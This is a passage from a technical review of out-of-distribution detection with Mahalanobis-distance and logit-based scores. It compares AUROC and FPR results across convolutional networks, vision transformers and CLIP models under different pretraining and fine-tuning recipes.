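On DNA, MD's AUROC depended on when training stopped. It was 66.19% after 50,000 steps, about the same as MSP's final AUROC. By 500,000 steps it had fallen to 53.10%, even though the classifier's accuracy had risen from 88.59% to 99.96% on training sequences and from 82.20% to 85.71% on test sequences. RMD improved along with the classifier. MD declined in the same way when Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained transformer on DNA, so convolution is not the cause. Neural collapse could be the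 cause, since the convolutional network's training accuracy was nearly perfect by the end, but Ren and colleagues did not measure it.

MD does much better when the OOD images look nothing like the training classes. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with the house numbers of SVHN as OOD images, and measured an AUROC of 93.92% for plain MD and 89.33% for Euclidean distance. Lee and colleagues had already found that plain MD performed much better than MSP on the same pair of datasets.

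Plain MD did not beat ODIN, a softmax-based score that reached 96.7% on this pair. ODIN flattens the softmax probabilities and changes each image slightly to raise its score. It had an advantage in this comparison because Kamoi and Kobayashi chose its settings using SVHN images, while plain MD has no settings to choose.

That kind of tuning also explains some of the near-perfect early results of the full 2018 method, which learned its layer weights from examples of OOD images. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested the method with examples from a different source than the test images. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC for detecting TinyImageNet images was 98.2% after tuning on TinyImageNet but 58.4% after tuning on SVHN. On LSUN, a set of scenes, it fell from 98.2% to 43.4%, worse than guessing. ODIN's AUROC also fell, from 87.6% to 57.0% on TinyImageNet. The early results therefore show how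 well the method can do when its user already knows what the OOD images will look like.

### Small convolutional networks beside pretrained transformers

Müller and Hein ran the same test on a set of CIFAR-100 classifiers that includes three convolutional networks trained from scratch and several pretrained networks. This makes the two kinds easier to compare than results from different papers would. The table gives FPRs in percent, averaged over six OOD sets. ResNeXt is a ResNet variant that splits its filters into groups.

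| Network | MSP | MaxLogit | KNN | MD | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.6 | 79.9 | 76.6 | 79.5 | 76.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 76.9 | 75.3 | 74.4 | 76.6 | 75.8 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 73.2 | 77.7 | 86.6 |
| ViT, small, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 52.2 | 37.6 | 31.9 | 25.5 | 34.1 |
| ViT, base, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 48.0 | 31.3 | 26.5 | 26.3 | 33.8 |

On the ResNet-18, the choice of score hardly matters. All five scores wrongly accept between 76% and 81% of the OOD images, and MD is level with MaxLogit. On the small pretrained ViT, the five range from 25.5% to 52.2%, with MD at the low end. The distance scores improve the most between the two models. MD improves by 54 points, compared with 42 for MaxLogit and 28 for MSP.

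MD does not lag here, although it did on the Wide ResNet with the same training set. One reason is that Ren and colleagues used only CIFAR-10, a near-OOD set, while four of Müller and Hein's six OOD sets are far-OOD, such as handwritten digits and textures.

Their CIFAR-10 results vary more between networks. On a ResNet-18, MD was clearly worse, with an FPR of 69.5% against 56.4% for MSP and 40.3% for MaxLogit. On the ResNeXt, MD was better than both, with an FPR of 41.2% against 53.2% for MSP and 50.4% for MaxLogit. On a ResNet-34, MD was slightly worse than MSP by FPR (54.5% against 52.0%) but better by AUROC (91.5% against 88.1%).

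### Near and far separately, from CIFAR to ImageNet

The OpenOOD benchmark allows a more systematic comparison because it reports near-OOD and far-OOD results separately for training sets of different sizes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, trained ResNet-18s from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1k, and averaged the results over three training runs for each dataset. For ImageNet-1k they used a published ResNet-50 with 76.2% accuracy. The table gives AUROCs in percent.

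| Network and training data | OOD images | MSP | Energy | MD | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | near | 88.0 | 87.6 | 84.2 | 89.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | far | 90.7 | 91.2 | 89.7 | 92.2 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | near | 80.3 | 80.9 | 58.7 | 80.2 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | far | 77.8 | 79.8 | 69.4 | 82.9 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-200 | near | 83.3 | 82.5 | 61.9 | 82.6 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-200 | far | 90.1 | 90.9 | 74.7 | 88.1 |
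| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k | near | 76.0 | 75.9 | 55.4 | 77.0 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k | far | 85.2 | 89.5 | 74.3 | 86.4 |

MD comes last in every row. On near-OOD images it is about 4 points behind MSP for CIFAR-10 and more than 20 behind for each of the larger training sets. On far-OOD images the gap is smaller, between 1 and 15 points, and for CIFAR-10 it is within the variation between training runs.

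For the two ImageNet classifiers, Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD sets into "near" and "far" by how difficult detectors found them, because ImageNet has too many classes to sort them by subject matter. The near-OOD group consists of NINCO and SSB-hard, which is badly contaminated. But the contamination affects every score in the row, so it is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap between two of them.

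RMD again behaves very differently from MD. On near-OOD images, it beats MSP for CIFAR-10 and is within a point of it for the other three training sets. On far-OOD images, it beats Energy on both CIFAR sets and trails it by about three points on both ImageNet sets. Subtracting the distance to a single Gaussian therefore removes most of MD's deficit.

The nearest-neighbour score (KNN) does best on far-OOD images, where it beat MSP and Energy on AUROC for all four training sets (93.0%, 82.4%, 93.2% and 90.2%, in table order). On near-OOD images, KNN scored 90.6% on CIFAR-10, ahead of both, but it trailed MSP on ImageNet-200, where KNN scored 81.6%, and by more on ImageNet-1k, where it scored 71.1%.

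The choice among purely logit-based scores matters little. MaxLogit and a version of MSP with rescaled logits were at most about a point better than the better of MSP and Energy. The strongest scores on the ResNet-50 compute Energy from altered features. ReAct reached 77.4% on near-OOD and 93.7% on far-OOD images. ASH, which removes small feature values and rescales the rest, reached 78.2% and 95.7%. On CIFAR-10, though, both were worse than Energy, ASH by more than ten points.

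Zhang and colleagues also tested a Mahalanobis score that combines several layers, as the 2018 method did. They tuned their detectors on held-out OOD images whose classes do not appear in the test sets. The combined score did worse than plain MD in all eight comparisons, and its near-OOD AUROC was 60.4% on CIFAR-10 and 46.3% on CIFAR-100. This fits Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding that the method relies on the right kind of tuning examples.

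Researchers still test new scores on these networks. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), for example, compares its method with older ones on OpenOOD's ResNet-18s and ResNet-50, and on two transformers. MD's reputation on convolutional networks therefore depends largely on a handful of trained models.

### The same architecture with different training

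Other trained models with the same architecture can give very different results. Müller and Hein tested their CIFAR-100 ResNet-18 on the same six OOD sets that OpenOOD used for its own. Averaged over those sets, MSP had an AUROC of 79.7% in their test and 78.6% in OpenOOD's, and RMD had 81.3% and 82.0%, but MD had 78.5% and 65.8%. Random variation between training runs cannot explain MD's 13-point difference, since OpenOOD's three runs differed by far less. The cause must be the training recipe or some detail of how the two groups computed the distance, and it hardly affected MSP or RMD.

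On ImageNet-1k the contrast is sharper. Müller and Hein tested two ResNet-50s that, like OpenOOD's, were trained only on ImageNet-1k. One comes from torchvision, the software library that also supplied OpenOOD's network, but was trained with a newer recipe that raised its accuracy to 80.9%. The other was trained contrastively, which pulls the features of images from the same class towards a common direction and pushes other classes away from it. The table gives the mean AUROC over the five OpenOOD sets, in percent. For OpenOOD's own network, this is the average of the near-OOD and far-OOD figures, weighted by the number of sets in each group.

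| ResNet-50 | Accuracy | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy | KNN | MD | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenOOD's network | 76.2 | 81.5 | 84.3 | 84.0 | 82.5 | 66.7 | 82.6 |
| Newer recipe | 80.9 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 52.6 | 79.7 | 86.5 | 84.6 |
| Contrastive training | 78.7 | 85.2 | 87.6 | 87.7 | 86.4 | 52.9 | 76.5 |

MD can have a large lead on a convolutional network trained from scratch. It was the worst score on OpenOOD's network, but on the network with the newer recipe it was the best of the scores that Müller and Hein tested. Its FPR there, the share of OOD images it accepted, was 49.5%, compared with 72.0% for MSP.

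Part of that lead comes from the logits getting worse. From the first row to the second, MD gains 20 points, while Energy loses 31 and falls close to chance. Energy does not use a covariance matrix or class means, so differences in how the two groups estimated them cannot explain its drop. The newer recipe must have changed the network's outputs substantially, but the comparison does not show which part of the recipe was responsible.

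MD's lead over MSP is also mostly on far-OOD data. On the three far-OOD sets, MD's FPR was 32.2% and MSP's was 66.2%, while on the two near-OOD sets they were 75.5% and 80.7%. On NINCO alone, the FPR was 69.9% for MD, 76.0% for MSP and 58.2% for RMD. Müller and Hein also tested a ResNet-101 and a ResNet-152 from the same library, and on NINCO RMD again did best, followed by MD and then MSP.

On the contrastively trained network, MD had an FPR of 95.5%, about what random scores would give, compared with 54.0% for MSP. Müller and Hein also ran 17 tests on very easy inputs, artificial images such as noise and plain colours, and counted a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of the images. MD failed all 17 on this network but passed them all on the ResNet-50 trained with the newer recipe.

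KNN had an FPR of 47.0% on the contrastive network, so the network's features do separate familiar from unfamiliar images. Contrastive training arranges features by direction, and KNN compares only direction, while plain MD is also affected by the feature norm. Dividing the features by their norm lowers MD's FPR to 44.5%.

The same thing happened with contrastively trained networks on CIFAR. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the FPR was 81.8% for MD and 19.5% for KNN, and for a ResNet-34 it was 78.7% and 22.5%. KNN's FPR on the three ordinary CIFAR-10 networks was more than twice as high, ranging from 45.6% to 55.9%, so contrastive training made KNN much better, but it made MD nearly useless.

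### Which score, which test, which recipe

Other modern convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet-1k give results similar to those of the ResNets with the newer recipe. Müller and Hein's table also includes a ConvNeXt and three sizes of EfficientNetV2, which together with the three ResNets make seven networks without contrastive training. On NINCO, MD had a lower FPR than MaxLogit on all seven and a lower FPR than MSP on all but the ConvNeXt, where MSP's was half a point lower. The mean FPRs were 68.5% for MSP, 71.2% for MaxLogit, 69.6% for KNN, 64.8% for MD and 55.5% for RMD.

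These networks are larger and more accurate than the ones that gave MD its poor reputation, and their training recipes are newer. The data don't separate the effects of these differences, but they do show that MD doesn't always lag on convolutional networks without pretraining, even on near-OOD images.

MD does better than the other scores on these networks, but they all do badly. An FPR of 64.8% means the detector accepts almost two thirds of the unfamiliar images, compared with less than half, on average, for the transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k. A good result on photographs also doesn't guarantee a good result on simpler images. On the ConvNeXt, MD failed 16 of the 17 tests with artificial images, and on the EfficientNets it failed between 11 and 13.

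The lag is therefore best described as a weakness of plain MD on networks trained with older, standard recipes, and it is greatest on near-OOD images and for training sets with 100 or more classes. RMD roughly matches the logit-based scores on the same networks, and KNN doesn't lag on far-OOD images. Contrastive training causes a separate, more severe failure that also affects RMD, which still accepted 90.2% of the OOD images on the contrastive ResNet-50.

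## Is it the architecture, the pretraining or the fine-tuning?

The Mahalanobis distance (MD) does best on vision transformers that were pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned in a particular way. Any of these three factors could be responsible. Few comparisons change only one of them at a time, but there are enough to narrow down the explanation. MD can do well without attention. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k usually lowers MD's error rate, but on average it lowers MaxLogit's by more. Fine-tuning has the largest effect of the three. Two ViTs that started from the same pretrained weights ended up with FPRs of 31.3% and 69.8%.

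### Other architectures with the same pretraining data

The first evidence on architecture came from Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They took five networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, fine-tuned them on one of the CIFAR datasets and used the other as near-OOD data. Two were ResNets from the BiT family, one with 50 layers and the other with 101 layers and three times the usual width. The others were a ViT, a hybrid in which a ResNet-50 feeds its output into a ViT, and an MLP-Mixer, which cuts the image into patches as a ViT does but combines them with fully connected layers instead of attention. The table gives accuracy and AUROC in percent.

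| Network | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | MSP, CIFAR-100 | MD, CIFAR-100 | MSP, CIFAR-10 | MD, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT ResNet, smaller | 87.0 | 81.2 | 81.7 | 85.9 | 95.5 |
| BiT ResNet, larger | 91.6 | 83.7 | 90.1 | 85.3 | 94.6 |
| MLP-Mixer, base | 90.4 | 90.2 | 95.3 | 96.3 | 97.9 |
| ViT, base | 91.0 | 91.9 | 95.5 | 97.7 | 98.4 |
| ResNet–ViT hybrid | 91.7 | 92.1 | 96.2 | 97.8 | 98.5 |

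The headings name the set used for fine-tuning. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the best earlier result was about 85%. The researchers tried a slightly easier version of the task themselves and scored about 96%, roughly the same as the ViT.

The Mixer scores almost as high as the ViT, so attention can't be the reason for the high scores. The hybrid scores highest, so convolutional layers aren't harmful in themselves. The smaller BiT is 14 points behind the ViT on CIFAR-100, but it is also a weaker classifier. The larger BiT is slightly more accurate than the ViT and still trails it by five points, so accuracy doesn't explain the whole difference. But the networks also differ in size and training recipe, and this comparison can't separate those effects from the effect of architecture.

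The table also shows that, on CIFAR-10, switching from the maximum softmax probability (MSP) to MD gained more than nine points on each BiT model but less than one point on the ViT, which had less room to improve. The ViT outperformed the BiT models with both scores, so its advantage was not specific to distance-based detection.

Fort and colleagues concluded that pretraining helps ViTs and Mixers more than it helps BiT. Their results can't establish this because they did not test any of these networks without pretraining, and later ImageNet results suggest otherwise. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested one BiT ResNet trained only on ImageNet-1k and another pretrained on ImageNet-21k. MD's FPR on NINCO was 83.5% on the first and 50.0% on the second, a larger improvement than on any transformer they tested both with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining. MD was five points worse than MSP on the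 first BiT and 18 points better on the second.

The Mixer's good result doesn't carry over to ImageNet. In Müller and Hein's comparison of 44 ImageNet classifiers, MD had an FPR of 73.4% on a Mixer with ImageNet-21k pretraining. The Mixer's accuracy is only 76.6%, but the tiny augreg ViT is less accurate and had a lower FPR, 61.6%. A convolutional network did about as well as the best transformer of its size class. MD's FPR was 30.3% on the base ConvNeXtV2 with ImageNet-21k pretraining and 31.3% on the base augreg ViT. The ConvNeXtV2 takes larger images, which may have helped it. MaxLogit did nearly as well as MD on this network, with an FPR of 31.9%.

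MD can perform very differently on networks with the same architecture. Müller and Hein's table includes four base ViTs with 16-pixel patches, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and MD's FPRs on them are 31.3%, 35.6%, 56.2% and 69.8%. MaxLogit's FPRs vary less, from 41.0% to 54.6%. Something about the training other than the pretraining dataset must account for most of the spread in MD's FPRs.

### The same networks with and without ImageNet-21k

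Several of the 44 networks come in two versions, one trained only on ImageNet-1k and one pretrained on ImageNet-21k first. The table gives FPRs on NINCO, in percent, for four such pairs. The last two columns show how many percentage points lower MD's FPR is than the other score's, so a negative number means MD did worse.

| Network | ImageNet-21k? | MSP | MaxLogit | MD | Lead over MSP | Lead over MaxLogit |
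|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augreg ViT, base | no | 72.2 | 71.1 | 62.9 | 9.3 | 8.2 |
| Augreg ViT, base | yes | 56.8 | 45.4 | 31.3 | 25.5 | 14.1 |
| DeiT3, base | no | 66.7 | 72.6 | 63.7 | 3.0 | 8.9 |
| DeiT3, base | yes | 61.0 | 55.2 | 52.5 | 8.5 | 2.7 |
| ConvNeXt, base | no | 64.1 | 71.4 | 64.6 | −0.5 | 6.8 |
| ConvNeXt, base | yes | 46.2 | 40.5 | 48.7 | −2.5 | −8.2 |
| SwinV2, base | no | 69.5 | 67.4 | 63.3 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
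| SwinV2, base | yes | 48.2 | 38.6 | 58.2 | −10.0 | −19.6 |

All three scores improved with pretraining on all four networks, but MD's lead over MaxLogit grew only on the augreg ViT. On the ConvNeXt and the SwinV2, MD was better than MaxLogit before pretraining and clearly worse after it.

The same data include six more pairs: a small augreg ViT, two other sizes of DeiT3 and three sizes of ConvNeXtV2. Over all ten pairs, pretraining lowered the FPR by an average of 22.6 points for MaxLogit, 16.9 for MD and 13.1 for MSP. MD's lead over MSP grew in seven pairs, while its lead over MaxLogit grew in four. Pretraining therefore tends to appear to favour distances when MD is compared only with MSP, and to do the opposite when MD is compared with MaxLogit. This is partly because MaxLogit has more room to improve, since it does worse than MSP on several modern networks trained only on ImageNet-1k.

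Pretraining doesn't always help, either. On the small DeiT3, it raised the FPRs of all three scores by one to five points, even though it made the classifier more accurate.

The SwinV2 comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of pretraining, because the pretrained version also takes larger images. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested two base SwinV2 networks with the same image size, and the contrast was even greater: pretraining lowered MaxLogit's FPR from 67.6% to 41.1% but MD's only from 63.9% to 62.8%. On a medium EfficientNetV2, pretraining lowered MaxLogit's FPR from 65.3% to 48.3% but raised MD's slightly, from 62.5% to 62.9%.

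Pretraining improved the SwinV2's features, but variation in the feature norm kept plain MD from benefiting. With length normalization, MD's FPR falls from 52.2% to 31.3% across Müller and Hein's SwinV2 pair.

Extra data of another kind made MD worse. Noisy student training uses one network to label a large collection of unlabelled images and then trains a second network on those labels. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested an EfficientNet-B7 trained this way on 300 million additional images. It was more accurate than the ordinary version, and MSP's FPR was about four points lower, but MD's FPR rose from 68.1% to 87.4%.

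A related question is whether pretraining needs labels. DINO trains a ViT without labels by teaching it to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same image. Fort and colleagues fine-tuned a DINO model on CIFAR-100 to 88.95% accuracy. They compared it with a ViT pretrained with labels, which they stopped fine-tuning early, at 88.71%, so that the two accuracies would be similar. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, MD's AUROC was 88.78% for the DINO model and 93.05% for the ViT pretrained with labels.

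Labels therefore seem to help, though they aren't essential. MD's lead over MSP was larger on the DINO model (7.5 points against 4.2). Fort and colleagues describe that model as pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but DINO's developers trained their published models on ImageNet-1k. If Fort and colleagues used one of those, some of the four-point gap could come from the smaller amount of data rather than the lack of labels.

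### 296 vision transformers

Published networks differ in too many ways for pairs like these to isolate the effect of individual training choices. *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection* (Müller and Hein, 2024) avoided this problem by testing 296 base-size ViTs from two earlier studies that had varied the training settings systematically.

Of these, 222 came from the augreg study by Steiner and colleagues, who trained ViTs on either ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k. They used two strengths of weight decay (a pull on the weights towards zero) and seven levels of augmentation, with or without dropout and a similar technique that skips layers at random. They then fine-tuned each network on ImageNet-1k for 20,000 steps, once with a learning rate of 0.01 and once with 0.03. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. The other 74 were CLIP models fine-tuned directly on ImageNet-1k.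 Some were "soups", which average the weights of several fine-tuned models.

With MaxLogit, the FPR on NINCO mostly followed classification accuracy, whatever the pretraining data, but with MD the pretraining data mattered a great deal. The ImageNet-21k models gave the lowest FPRs in the study, with the best below 30%. The CLIP models did much worse than the others, even worse than equally accurate models trained only on ImageNet-1k.

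Müller and Hein published every result for the 54 ImageNet-21k models with 16-pixel patches, which are 27 pretrained networks each fine-tuned at both rates. The table shows their average FPRs, in percent. The artificial images are the 17 easy tests that MD failed on many convolutional networks.

| Weight decay in pretraining | Fine-tuning rate | MaxLogit, NINCO | MD, NINCO | MD, artificial images |
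|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 49.5 | 33.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 49.2 | 37.9 | 51.7 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 51.0 | 36.4 | 24.3 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 47.8 | 38.0 | 57.6 |

On NINCO, MD had a lower FPR than MaxLogit on all 54 models, so its success on the augreg family is not limited to one well-chosen checkpoint. MD did better with the lower fine-tuning rate on 25 of the 27 pretrained networks, but only by about three points on average.

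MD's results on the artificial images depended heavily on the fine-tuning learning rate. At 0.03, MD accepted at least 27.5% of the images on every model. At 0.01, it accepted at most 1% on every model with the larger weight decay, but between 0% and 57% with the smaller one. MaxLogit never accepted more than 2.3%.

Classification accuracy does not predict this failure. Two of the 54 models tied for the highest accuracy, at 84.5%, but MD accepted none of the artificial images on one of them and 58.5% on the other. MaxLogit had its lowest average on NINCO with the opposite recipe, the smaller weight decay and the higher rate, so choosing a recipe to suit one score can hurt another.

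Müller and Hein recommend pretraining on ImageNet-21k with the larger weight decay, picking the networks with the highest pretraining accuracy, and fine-tuning them at the lower learning rate. This is reasonable advice for this family, but the study covers only two learning rates and two weight decays, and results from other families show that ImageNet-21k pretraining doesn't guarantee good performance with MD.

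### The same pretrained weights, fine-tuned twice

The clearest comparison involves augreg2, the network on which MD did so badly despite its ImageNet-21k pretraining. Müller and Hein note that it started from the same pretrained weights as the base augreg ViT. Its developers fine-tuned it with a different learning rate and different augmentation, and the resulting classifier was slightly more accurate (85.1% against 84.5%).

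| Base ViT | MSP | MaxLogit | MD | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augreg, ImageNet-1k only | 72.2 | 71.1 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Augreg, ImageNet-21k | 56.8 | 45.4 | 31.3 | 35.2 |
| Augreg2, ImageNet-21k | 62.1 | 54.6 | 69.8 | 58.5 |

Adding ImageNet-21k to the pretraining lowered MD's FPR by 32 points, but changing the fine-tuning recipe raised it by 38, leaving MD worse than on the ViT trained without ImageNet-21k. The logit-based scores also got worse, but they kept more than half of their gain from pretraining. The relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD), usually the more robust of the two distances, lost its whole gain as well.

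It isn't clear whether the learning rate or the augmentation was responsible. MD also failed 16 of the 17 artificial-image tests on augreg2, much as it did on the models fine-tuned at 0.03, so the learning rate is a plausible cause. A test that changed only one of the two would show which it was.

### Why the CLIP results disagree

In the study of 296 ViTs, MD was no better than logit-based scores on the CLIP models, and its FPR was commonly above 90%. But in their later comparison of 44 networks, Müller and Hein measured much lower FPRs for MD on NINCO, with 57.2% on a base CLIP model, 35.3% on a large one and 33.5% on a huge one. MD was still behind MaxLogit on all three, by 13, five and two points respectively.

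An extra stage of training may have given the later models' features the structure that MD needs. Between CLIP pretraining and fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k, their developers fine-tuned them on ImageNet-12k, a labelled subset of ImageNet-21k with about 12,000 classes.

The results of Bitterwolf and colleagues count against this. They tested two base CLIP models, one from OpenAI and one trained on the public LAION collection, each with and without the extra stage:

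| CLIP model | ImageNet-12k stage? | MSP | MaxLogit | MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | no | 61.9 | 61.6 | 52.7 |
| LAION | yes | 50.2 | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| OpenAI | no | 64.9 | 64.9 | 55.7 |
| OpenAI | yes | 48.8 | 43.7 | 57.7 |

The extra stage didn't help MD, but it helped the logit-based scores so much that they overtook MD on both models. Without it, MD was about nine points better than MSP, so going straight from CLIP to ImageNet-1k doesn't ruin MD either.

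That leaves the fine-tuning recipe as the most likely cause of the failures in the study of 296. Those 74 models were trained with different learning rates, numbers of epochs, augmentation and label smoothing, because the aim was a diverse set of models to average. Differences in image size may also have contributed.

Müller and Hein suggested instead that CLIP's training, which compares the directions of feature vectors, may produce features that don't suit MD. Consistent with this, a score that compares only directions had FPRs of 40.1% and 39.3% on the two models with the ImageNet-12k stage, well below MD's. But in the study of 296 models, scores of that type also failed completely on the soups, where they should have worked if direction were all that mattered.

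MD can still work well on models that learn from captions. SigLIP is a later model that also learns from images and captions. A version fine-tuned directly on ImageNet-1k had an FPR of 36.4% with MD, better than 44.2% with MaxLogit and 50.3% with MSP.

### Before and after fine-tuning

A distance-based score needs features but no logits, so it works on a pretrained network without fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues tested pretrained networks on the CIFAR datasets before and after fine-tuning. The table gives AUROCs in percent.

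| Network | Training data | OOD data | MD before | MD after | RMD before | RMD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, base | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 67.19 | 94.42 | 79.91 | 93.09 |
| ViT, base | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 84.88 | 99.87 | 89.73 | 98.82 |
| BiT ResNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.70 | 94.57 | 89.87 | 94.94 |

(For the BiT ResNet with CIFAR-100, the paper gives identical figures before and after, probably a copying error.)

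Pretraining alone did not make MD a good detector. It scored 67.19% on the ViT's pretrained features, compared with 74.91% on the Wide ResNet that Ren and colleagues had trained from scratch. Fine-tuning the ViT on CIFAR-100 then raised the score by 27 points. On CIFAR-10, the ViT started about two points behind the ResNet and finished five points ahead, so its advantage in this test appeared only during fine-tuning.

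Before fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, RMD was almost 13 points better than MD on the ViT, and afterwards it was slightly worse. RMD subtracts distance unrelated to class. Ren and colleagues conjecture that pretrained features vary a lot in ways irrelevant to the new classes, and that fine-tuning removes much of this variation, leaving RMD with little to correct.

The same thing happens at ImageNet scale. Müller and Hein tested their 27 pretrained networks on NINCO before fine-tuning, and MD's FPR ranged from 38.6% to 86.8%. Fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k lowered it for every network. In the most extreme case, it fell from 84.4% to 30.9%.

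Fine-tuning also reduced differences that pretraining had created. Before fine-tuning, the average FPR was 51.1% for networks with the larger weight decay and 70.2% for those with the smaller. After fine-tuning at the lower rate, the averages were 33.4% and 36.4%. How well MD works on a network straight after pretraining is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work after fine-tuning.

Müller and Hein hypothesize that the larger weight decay gives the feature space a helpful structure during pretraining, and that a small learning rate preserves it. This fits the NINCO results fairly well, but not the results on artificial images. Before fine-tuning, MD failed at least 11 of the 17 artificial-image tests on each of the 27 networks. After gentle fine-tuning, it passed nearly all of them on the networks with the larger weight decay. Gentle fine-tuning must therefore have created this ability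 rather than preserved it, perhaps from some structure that the larger weight decay had made possible.

More fine-tuning isn't always better. Before any fine-tuning, MD's AUROC on DNA was 48.46%, about chance, using features from the pretrained BERT model. It rose to a peak of 77.49% during fine-tuning, then fell. Fort and colleagues report the peak as their main result on DNA, and they chose the stopping point using validation data that included OOD sequences.

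### Had the pretrained networks already seen the "unknown" classes?

ImageNet-21k's classes include most everyday animals and objects, so a network pretrained on it was probably trained on labelled examples of many classes that the OOD test later treats as unknown. The good results might show only that the network had already learned those classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues trace this objection to Hendrycks and colleagues, who raised it about the CIFAR tests.

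The objection is serious because even slight exposure to the unknown classes can help. When Fort and colleagues gave a simple classifier one labelled image from each OOD class, along with features from the fine-tuned hybrid, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 rose from 96.2% to 98.7%. Their DNA model also had some indirect exposure, since its unlabelled pretraining data included bacteria from outside the ten known classes, though not the ones in the final test.

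Bitterwolf and colleagues tested the objection on NINCO. They checked each of its 64 classes against ImageNet-21k and found that 55 overlapped and nine did not. If pretraining helps because the network has seen the classes before, it should help more on the 55 than on the nine. The table shows how many points lower a network's FPR was with ImageNet-21k pretraining than without it.

| Network | MD, 9 new classes | MD, 55 seen classes | MaxLogit, 9 new classes | MaxLogit, 55 seen classes |
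|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augreg ViT, base | 24.9 | 33.8 | 22.7 | 31.0 |
| SwinV2, base | 18.8 | −1.8 | 9.0 | 29.4 |
| DeiT3, base, larger images | 16.3 | 9.1 | 4.0 | 18.9 |
| DeiT3, base, smaller images | 14.6 | 8.1 | 4.3 | 14.1 |
| ConvNeXt, base | 28.3 | 14.2 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| BiT ResNet | 42.3 | 32.1 | 12.3 | 20.3 |
| EfficientNetV2, medium | 3.5 | −1.1 | 17.7 | 16.8 |
| Mean | 21.2 | 13.5 | 13.2 | 23.2 |

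On six of the seven networks, pretraining helped MD more with classes that ImageNet-21k doesn't contain, contrary to the objection. It helped MaxLogit more with classes that ImageNet-21k does contain, also on six of the seven, so the objection may be partly right for logit-based scores.

However, nine classes are very few, and they may differ from the other 55 in difficulty or subject. Bitterwolf and colleagues urge caution for this reason, and they saw no substantial difference between the two groups overall. The table is stronger evidence that MD's gains don't depend on overlap than that overlap harms MD.

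The exception is the augreg ViT, and MD's reputation comes largely from results on this network. Pretraining improved MD by nine points more on classes in the pretraining data than on new ones, so this overlap may account for some of the improvement. But MaxLogit also gained eight points more on the seen classes. After pretraining, MD led MaxLogit by 10.1 points on the new classes and 10.4 on the seen ones, so overlap doesn't explain why MD is the better score on this network.

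Pretraining on a class doesn't guarantee that a detector will later flag it as out-of-distribution. ImageNet-21k has a fur seal class, yet the best detector, a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, accepted nearly all of NINCO's fur seal images as in-distribution.

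## Which directions of feature space reveal unfamiliar inputs?

Two vision transformers fine-tuned differently from the same pretrained weights can differ by 38 points in the FPR of the Mahalanobis distance (MD), so the arrangement of the features must matter a great deal. MD is a sum with one term for each principal direction of the shared covariance, so researchers can check which directions separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Two early studies of convolutional networks reached nearly opposite answers. One found the signal in the many directions where training features hardly vary, and the other found it in the directions where they vary most. The difference between far-OOD and near-OOD images explains much, but not all, of this conflict.

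### What each direction adds to the distance

Each term of the sum is the squared deviation from the nearest class mean along one direction, $y_d^2$, divided by the within-class variance $\lambda_d$:

$$\mathrm{MD} = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{y_d^2}{\lambda_d}$$

Dividing by $\lambda_d$ amplifies deviations along low-variance directions for both familiar and unfamiliar images. Each $\lambda_d$ is the average of $y_d^2$ over the training images, with each image measured from its own class mean, so every term $y_d^2/\lambda_d$ averages exactly 1 on the training set. A direction with almost no variance therefore adds as much to a familiar image's distance, on average, as the direction with the most variance. A low-variance direction helps detection only if unfamiliar images deviate by more standard deviations along it than familiar ones do, and otherwise adds only noise.

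Several other scores differ from MD mainly in how they weight the directions. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) write them all as the distance $(h-a)^{\top} M (h-a)$ with different matrices $M$ and reference points $a$. The identity matrix gives squared Euclidean distance, and the inverse covariance gives MD. The residual part of ViM ignores the high-variance directions and weights all the others equally, while some later scores use only the high-variance directions. Scores of both kinds have done well on benchmarks, which suggests that no single set of directions always reveals unfamiliar inputs.

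### Far-OOD images stand out along low-variance directions

Kamoi and Kobayashi studied a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, which has 512 features. The first nine principal directions accounted for about 70% of the variance around the class means. They computed the Mahalanobis distance from these nine directions and from the other 503 separately, and tested both versions on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images. They also tested a version that ignores the labels and measures the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features.

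| Score | Directions used | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MD | all 512 | 93.92 |
| MD | 1–9 | 88.09 |
| MD | 10–512 | 94.05 |
| Single Gaussian | all 512 | 93.92 |
| Single Gaussian | 10–512 | 93.94 |

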